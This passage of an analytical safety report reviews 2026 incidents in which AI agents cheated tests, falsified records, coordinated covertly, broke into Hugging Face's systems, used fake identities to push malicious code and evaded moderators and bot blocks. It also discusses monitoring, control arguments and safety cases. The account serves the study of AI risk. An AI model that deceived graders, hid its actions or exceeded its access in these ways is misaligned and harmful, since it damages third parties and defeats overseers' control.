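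METR had far more non-public data when it reviewed the part on automated research in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it questions Anthropic's assessment of how far the models had advanced, because METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

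METR had tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of rogue deployment in late 2026. The detailed assessment it published in November covered a different subject, how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives its central estimate of the speedup as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

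Faster research makes the findings from February and March go out of date sooner, though it doesn't show that agents have become better at maintaining a rogue deployment. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. If progress had run at 1.9 times its earlier rate throughout the eight months from March to November, it would have equaled about 15 months of progress at the old rate. Much of that progress may have been on easily checked tasks, where agents were already strong, so their judgment and stealth could have fallen further behind.

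Measuring the change has become difficult. METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities in June because it had too few hard tasks ready. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. To show that its agents still can't sustain a robust rogue deployment, a company would need new tests with opponents who adapt. Such tests take expert time to run and are much harder to score than tests of whether a program works.

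## What agents did in real incidents

In 2026, agents were involved in incidents with real companies and people, some of whom fought back. Nobody controlled what the agents knew or how hard their tasks were, as researchers would in an experiment. But the records show which skills the agents used when they caused harm and whose goals they were pursuing.

### From an impossible task to an attack on Hugging Face

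The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The instructions prohibited any other method. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score that week was 7.8%.

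Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Many examined an internal server they could install software from, and noticed traces of other agents there.

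One agent discovered that it could create folders on this server. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it realized that other agents could read the folder names and asked for help in one. Within three hours of that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

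The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail anyone who had used the wrong method, so they spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. This failure to infer what OpenAI's test would reward made them more dangerous, because a correct guess would have removed their main reason to continue.

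A second agent, which had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. It directed other agents to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

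The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. The founder noticed that the site hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks and asked the board for login details. On 10 July, another agent found working ones exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on the servers, and the group spread through the company's systems. In total, about 700 agents took part.

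The agents stopped before reaching their goal. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the attack's 11 main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Exploration and sub-goals in the attack

The table marks the main skill behind each step.

| Step | What the agents did | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
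| Finding the task impossible | Studied the target program and the specified flaw | Exploration |
| Seeking a pass anyway | Pursued the test's score by methods the instructions ruled out | Sub-goal formation |
| Finding one another | Noticed other agents' traces and tested what the folders could do | Exploration |
| Understanding the scorer | Decided that they needed to know how it worked, then looked for evidence | Sub-goal formation, then exploration |
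| Sharing out work | Split the problem into projects and assigned them | Sub-goal formation |
| Attacking Hugging Face | Chose it as a source of clues, then searched its systems | Sub-goal formation, then exploration |
| Risking their own runs for others | Gave up their chance of passing to gain information for the group | Sub-goal formation, or possibly originating ends |

The discovery of the message board is weaker evidence of exploration than it seems. The server ran a familiar kind of software, and OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards during training since May, so some of them may have learned to look for one. After OpenAI shut down an earlier board, agents set up a new one. Fortune (2026) called them persistent for this, but they had apparently rediscovered the idea, because they started running after OpenAI erased the earlier messages on 6 July. Erasing the messages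 had not removed the models' tendency to make message boards.

The search through Hugging Face's systems is better evidence because Hugging Face, unlike the designers of the Toronto test network, had been trying to keep intruders out. Its defenses blocked some of the agents as bots, and those agents looked for ways around the block.

Even so, the agents explored inefficiently. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought it might find hidden logs of other agents' attempts. Exploring this way loses points in ARC-AGI-3, but at Hugging Face it was a large part of the harm, because hundreds of agents were searching the company's private systems with little reason to think it would help them.

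### How numbers made up for individual limits

Each agent in the test shut down as soon as it submitted an answer, so it could never find out how the scorer treated that answer. One agent realized that, before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. The program might disrupt the grading and cause the agent that left it to fail. That agent would also be gone before the report arrived, so only the other agents could learn from it. After many failed attempts, one such report showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

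Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for volunteers who had little budget left and sometimes pressuring them. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to an experiment that would end its run. It believed that having already seen its flag would disqualify it, and it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Another agent agreed to a test that could crash its machine and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a fatal mistake ends the run, but here it ended only one of about 1,200 runs, and the remaining agents learned from it.

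The agents also had to make each discovery only once. Two agents made the three discoveries that opened up Hugging Face, and hundreds used them. If each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of making a particular discovery, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. The real benefit of having many agents was probably smaller, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and would tend to miss the same things.

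Having many agents also wasted effort. Agents duplicated each other's work and spread confident but false theories about when their machines would restart. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

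### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that these agents had deliberately misled them.

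The records were incomplete too. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets had wiped parts of some transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They didn't investigate the earlier boards in training or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

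The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on how common such behavior is. Nobody has published a count of the runs in which nothing happened, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the total only as "tens of thousands". If the total was at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack grew joined in.

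Most of the agents may therefore have been willing to join but never found the board. If so, weak exploration protected Hugging Face from them. But many of the agents that never found the board may have had solvable tasks and no reason to look for it. Transcripts of the uneventful runs could distinguish between these explanations.

### Fake identities on GitHub

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute had an incident while testing seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks. The models had deliberately been given internet access, and their developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* does give the number of uneventful runs, which was 112 out of 122. The other 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by GPT-5.6 Sol.

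In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

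The agent had to explore a good deal and form many sub-goals to get this far. It then failed to persuade a suspicious person, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents were weak at modeling an adversary. UK AISI warns that the outcome was close in several cases and depended on human vigilance, so a slightly more convincing agent might have succeeded.

The agents also worked together across runs. Like the agents at OpenAI, they found a way to pass on what they had learned, although nobody had connected them. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

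UK AISI concludes that the agent took these actions to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made agents believe that no legitimate solution existed. It isn't clear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so we can't fully tell from the transcripts whether it was willing to deceive them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the rate for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one of 35 runs. The challenge was unusually hard and the safeguards were off, so neither figure is an estimate of how these models behave in ordinary use.

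### A public wiki and smaller workarounds

OpenAI's agents had used a public website as a message board before the attack on Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed the incident.

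The agents' aim again came from a test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were trading answers and discussing ways around the restrictions on their test environment. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) describes similar activity elsewhere by agents that seem to have come from OpenAI.

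According to Willison's timeline of the incident, agents on the wiki noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach those last. They had inferred a rule from the moderator's behavior and found a way to exploit it, as a good player of ARC-AGI-3 might. However, the rule was easy to spot, and the moderator wasn't trying to hide it.

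Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of smaller incidents. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. An agent needs to form some sub-goals to get around such limits, but it needs little exploration because it already knows what is blocking it.

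Anthropic had reported four more serious cases in September, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that believes such an instruction has no reason to avoid harming its targets. Better exploration could have made Claude safer here, if it had discovered that the systems were real and stopped.

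The rate of such cases depends heavily on which runs and actions one counts. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four cases of that severity, but most of those runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. The 21% for Mythos 5 comes from runs in which the model had internet access and a very hard task, and it includes less serious actions.

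### Whether any agent adopted a final aim of its own

Almost everything the agents did at Hugging Face can be traced to ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
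| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Instrumental convergence predicts the agents' interest in infrastructure and login details, but that interest doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake. The agent that had assigned much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its test. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ended soon afterwards. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

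It is harder to explain why the agents helped one another. Their tasks didn't include instructions to cooperate, yet many agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some described this as altruistic. Helping one another is the best candidate for a final goal that didn't come from their tasks.

But there are more ordinary explanations. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Agents that believed they had already failed would have given up little by volunteering. The agents were also helping each other pass OpenAI's test. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could let an agent that had already passed find a board where others were working on something unrelated, and see whether it still gave up its own resources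 to help them.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, raises the possibility that channels like this could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. The Hugging Face records don't clearly show this, but they cover less than a week. In the other incidents, too, the agents' known actions served a task or got around an obstacle to one. None of the incidents clearly shows an agent forming a final aim of its own.

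### Halfway to a takeover, or trying too hard to pass

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the earlier cases, single agents had altered tests or opened answer files. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted their individual runs, and tried to falsify the evidence.

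Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. At the end of August, she expected leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. Governments and armies might depend on the same systems by the time anyone noticed.

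Others object to calling the agents "rogue". One reader of Cotra's argument suggested that the systems were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. OpenAI's account supports part of this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the models had judged some tasks impossible, which appears to have motivated them to cheat.

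The evidence favors the objectors on where the agents' aims came from. The agents were not a rogue deployment in the usual sense either, because OpenAI had launched them and they were still running on its computers. Cotra's "halfway" is also a judgment, since there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The second half could be much harder, because agents would have to stay hidden from people who were looking for them. These agents rarely tried to hide from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered.

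The agents' aim came from a test, but this did little to restrain them. Thorstad had argued that an agent's other values can keep it from pursuing something useful. Many of these agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. The transcript search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

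The two readings also suggest different remedies. If agents cause harm because they are trying to pass impossible tests, developers can remove those tests and isolate the agents properly. If agents have begun to value their group or their access to computers for its own sake, better tests won't be enough. The first remedy may not be enough even when the aim comes from the task. In some runs in the UK incident, the agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

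## Whether a low exploration score can support a safety claim

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face the same week it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its low score did not mean it would be harmless in an unfamiliar system. A few other models also have both a game score and a record of dangerous ability or behavior, which allows a comparison.

### Game scores beside dangerous results

The game scores in the table come from ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. The replication rates come from Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* and leave out refusals.

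| Model | Game score and date (2026) | Test condition | Replication result, incident or rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20%, March | Official harness, high effort | Hacked a server and installed a working model there in 33% of attempts (May) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, March | Official harness, maximum effort | Did the same in 81% of attempts (May) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8%, 9 July | Official harness | Ran about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face (July); took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 UK AISI runs |
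| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, September | Standard harness, maximum effort | OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is not a test of replication (September) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9%, September | Provider Adapter, high effort | As above |

With 36 attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. Even GPT-5.4's lower bound is far too high to support a safety claim.

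Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on both tests, but this is little evidence about exploration because the game scores are so close to zero. Completing the first, tutorial level of a five-level game at human speed earns a fifteenth of that game's score, or 0.12% of the total across 55 games. In a six-level game, it earns 0.09%. Opus 4.6's score is therefore equivalent to completing about four to six tutorial levels, and GPT-5.4's to about two. A difference of about three easy levels can't explain why Opus 4.6 succeeded at replication more than twice as often as GPT-5.4.

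Scores this low may not rank models correctly by exploration ability. The blogger ddxgz, citing ARC Prize's figures, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, yet Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after Opus 4.6 had spent months stuck in the last cave.

Astra outperformed Sol by much more in the game than in hacking. With the Standard harness, Astra's game score was eight times Sol's. On ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that the July agents were trying to pass, Willison reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol, a ratio of only about 1.4. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible by the permitted method, which leaves less room for improvement. Even so, Sol was already a capable hacker despite its low game score.

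Some dangerous behavior predates the game scores. According to Live Science, in a December 2025 study by researchers linked to Alibaba, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and acquired resources by mining cryptocurrency without permission. ARC Prize released the full set of games months later.

The comparison shows that a model scoring below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 can hack a simple server and install a working model on it. It doesn't settle whether such a model could keep copies running for months against active defenders, a task that depends much more on exploration than Palisade's did.

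Sol's case is weaker evidence about individual ability, because most of the attackers ran on another model and the agents shared their discoveries. Sol took part in the attack despite its low score, but a group of only Sol agents might not have found a way in.

### Whether the models explored better than they scored

The low scores could also result from poor elicitation. Opus 4.6 may be able to explore well enough to replicate, but have played the games under conditions that hid this ability.

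The 0.5% and 81% scores come from different harnesses as well as different tasks. Palisade gave Opus 4.6 a command line, approved every command automatically, and let it do the whole job in one session. ARC Prize gave it no tools and deleted its private reasoning after every move.

The official harness did lower scores, and OpenAI also gives evidence from outside the benchmark that Sol could learn new games. Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game is less unfamiliar than its release date suggests, since it has a well-known predecessor and its cards state what they do, but a model that could barely learn anything new would probably not have won.

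It is hard to say how much of the March weakness this explains. If better memory had tripled Opus 4.6's score, as it nearly did for Sol, the result would still have been only 1.5%. But harness effects in these games tend to be all or nothing, so multiplying a near-zero score is a poor way to estimate them. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one public game and did nothing for it in another. If a harness had produced the larger gain in a tenth of the hidden games, the model would have scored about 10% overall, or about 50% if it had done so in half of them. Since the harness made no difference in the second public game, some of the weakness was probably real.

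A developer who had relied on the low score to support a safety claim would have been wrong under either explanation. If the harness hid the models' ability, the score didn't measure exploration properly. If the models really were poor explorers, that weakness didn't stop them from completing Palisade's task.

The choice matters more for the theoretical question of whether exploration is a strict precondition. Opus 4.6 is a counterexample only if it truly explored badly. If it explored well whenever it could remember what it had done, its success at replication is what someone who believes in the precondition would predict.

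An experimenter could separate the two explanations by swapping the harnesses. Opus 4.6 would attempt Palisade's task with the memory limits of the official game harness, then play the hidden games with a command line and a full record of its reasoning. If its replication rate fell sharply under the memory limits and its game score rose with better tools, the harness would explain most of the difference between the two results. If it still replicated and still failed the games, the two tests would be measuring largely separate skills.

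### The inability argument

An argument that a model is safe because it explores badly is an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of four kinds of argument that can be used in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The paper illustrates the four kinds with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security company vouches for its safety (deference).

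An inability argument has to hold in any setting the AI system could realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In the version Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team of experts who think like attackers first lists the ways the system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs safe "proxy tasks" that any system capable of those strategies should be able to complete. Finally, the developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on them, and argues that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use.

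Using an ARC test as a proxy is a plausible idea. Clymer and colleagues' list of existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities includes François Chollet's 2019 work on general reasoning, which introduced the first ARC puzzles.

The weight of the argument rests on the capable models, because a useful proxy task is one that they hardly ever fail. Let $C$ mean that a model is capable of the harmful act and $F$ that it fails the proxy task. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model is capable even though it failed:

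$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)+P(F\mid \text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C)}.$$

Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model can hack a simple server and install a copy of itself, and that 90% of incapable models fail the proxy test. A failure then lowers their estimate to about 2% if 5% of capable models also fail, but only to about 28% if 80% of them do. The results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 suggest that ARC-AGI-3 was closer to the second, nearly uninformative case in the spring of 2026, at least for targets as simple as Palisade's.

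In practice, developers have relied on their models' inability to do harm as evidence of safety. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would depend on this kind of argument but that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues reached a similar view because they judge that an AI system able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, could probably also support itself and replicate on the internet.

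### What an exploration test would have to provide

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test how a model copes without preparation, not as a safety test. The benchmark's rules on elicitation are close to the opposite of what a safety case needs, because a safety evaluator wants to know how well the model could do after a determined person had prepared it. *ARC-AGI-3* treats training on lookalike games as a form of overfitting and tries to discount any gains from it. But Clymer and colleagues regard training on human demonstrations as the best current way to bring out a hidden ability, so a safety evaluator could train a model on recordings of people playing some of the games, then test it on the rest.

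The more a model practices in similar environments, the less unfamiliar any exploration test becomes, so a high score after training may no longer reflect exploration. But a low score after training would be much stronger evidence of inability than anything ARC Prize reported in March. An evaluator could keep some novelty by training the model to explore in one kind of environment, such as small games, and testing it in another, such as computer networks. The evaluator would also need some assurance that the model wasn't failing on purpose.

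A proxy task must also be relevant to the harm. For lasting replication, the task might take place in a large network where few machines are vulnerable, some are decoys, and defenders change their methods after each attack. The agent would receive a goal but no list of targets. ARC-AGI-3 has none of these features, and it also tests goal inference, which an agent doesn't need if a person has told it to replicate.

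An exploration test that gives one agent one game also doesn't measure how much agents benefit from sharing discoveries. In the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI had launched to work separately organized themselves into a group. Clymer and colleagues recommend assessing each part of an AI system alone, then asking what harm the parts could do by interacting. To support a safety claim about thousands of agents on connected machines, an evaluator would have to let many agents take the exploration test together.

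A low score also doesn't show how much room a model has to improve before it becomes dangerous. In March, a best score of 0.50% would have looked very far from danger, but within about half a year the best score was 99.9%. The jump was surprising partly because the scoring formula pushed a wide range of abilities down towards zero. Nobody has established which game score corresponds to which dangerous ability, so a developer can't say how far a model is from the threshold. For Palisade's simple targets, the threshold seems to have been below 0.2%.

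Testing the dangerous task directly doesn't guarantee a long warning. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced no working copies in 85 attempts in Palisade's test, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate was below about 3.5%. GPT-5.4 came out four months later and succeeded a third of the time.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous one. For example, Palisade recorded how far each attempt got, which showed that Claude Opus 4 was closer to replication than its final success rate suggested. An exploration test might similarly record whether an agent found the rare weak machine, noticed that a method had stopped working, and worked out why.

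ARC Prize does best on repeated testing. It has scored new models soon after release all year, and since September it has reported results with both harnesses. But a model's abilities can change after it is scored, even if its developer doesn't modify it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% through changes to the harness alone. A developer whose safety claim relies on a model's inability would have to repeat the test whenever someone publishes a much better harness, and be able to withdraw the model if the new score is too high to support the claim. Developers can't withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, so the margin then has to cover every later improvement in harnesses and training methods.

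Some models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, still scored below 3% in autumn 2026. They may well be too weak to replicate, but their scores are no basis for saying so, because Opus 4.6 scored in the same range.

### A more limited claim

A low score on a better test could still support a safety claim that includes monitoring. This would be a control argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms. The developer would have to show only that the agent couldn't succeed under the restrictions in place, rather than that it could never succeed.

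The company could use an exploration test on a realistic copy of its network to help estimate how often an attempt succeeds, and could test its monitoring to estimate how often defenders catch a failed attempt. Suppose it wanted to keep the overall chance of success before detection below 1%. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, if 1% of attempts succeed, the overall chance would be about 2% even if defenders caught half of all failed attempts. If only 0.1% succeed, catching a tenth of failed attempts would bring the overall chance down to about 1%.

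The estimate would have to assume that the agent uses its best available strategy. Under this assumption, which Clymer and colleagues build into control arguments, the developer could not use the average of ordinary test runs without adjustment. An agent that wanders during a test might behave more carefully if it knew that a mistake would end its run. The developer would also have to count every agent with similar access.

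### How company frameworks treat autonomy and replication

AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they test for and the safeguards each level of ability requires. Replication used to be more prominent in these frameworks than it is now.

Anthropic's early policy treated the ability to survive and replicate on the internet as a trigger for stricter security. As Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, a model is probably safe if it can't replicate on its own, which is an inability argument. If it can, it is probably still safe if its weights are secure and the company monitors its actions well enough, which is a control argument.

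According to Palisade, Anthropic's 2024 version reduced replication to a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require the stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. The 2026 version removed replication from the thresholds for that level. Anthropic now also examines sabotage in separate reports. It published the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, the month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, so the model's 0.50% score on ARC-AGI-3 can't have been part of the case for its safety.

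Google DeepMind made a similar change. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version focused instead on whether a model has enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Situational awareness overlaps with exploration because it includes working out the relevant details of one's surroundings, but a model could acquire much of it from documents or training.

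In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement, which could delay a release. It moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" and "Long-range Autonomy" to a list of research topics because it judged that the threat models weren't mature enough. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

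In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was advancing too quickly for OpenAI's approach, and pointed to the RepliBench results published that week. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail. Live Science cites a 2025 study that offers an argument for OpenAI's side. It held that the ability to copy itself doesn't make an agent dangerous, and that its persistence, objectives and access matter far more.

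The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not replicate, so a threshold for replication alone would have missed the danger. But they did carry out a long series of steps that nobody had directed. OpenAI calls this ability long-range autonomy, and had left it untracked along with replication.

The change also matters less for replication by hacking than it appears, because OpenAI's replication category excludes cases that depend on an ability it already tracks. An agent that spreads by breaking into servers, as Palisade's did, would come under cybersecurity. The replication category mainly covers agents that pay their own costs, and the business trials suggest that agents were still bad at earning money honestly in late 2026.

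Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can argue for safety by claiming that a misaligned model has a "Lack of Autonomous Capability", using tests that show the model can't carry out the threat by itself. The framework doesn't mention exploration or goal-setting as separate abilities. The closest it comes to a goal-setting threshold is in the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by devising and executing new attacks on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". This describes forming sub-goals, since a person supplies the final goal.

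OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, adds three tiers for loss of control. At the first, a model can complete complex tasks but falls short of an expert. At the second, it works at an expert's level and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, for example in acquiring resources "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. Good exploration would help a model reach the third tier, but no tier depends on an exploration score.

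The same document allows for tests that can rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm it. An exploration test could serve this purpose only if capable models almost never failed it, and ARC-AGI-3 didn't meet that condition in March. OpenAI also treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has assumed that models crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A company that followed both practices would not have accepted GPT-5.4's score of 0.20% as proof that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

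By autumn 2026, OpenAI could no longer argue that its models were too weak at hacking to be dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was already rewriting its framework. Its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, all of which assume that the model may be capable of causing harm.
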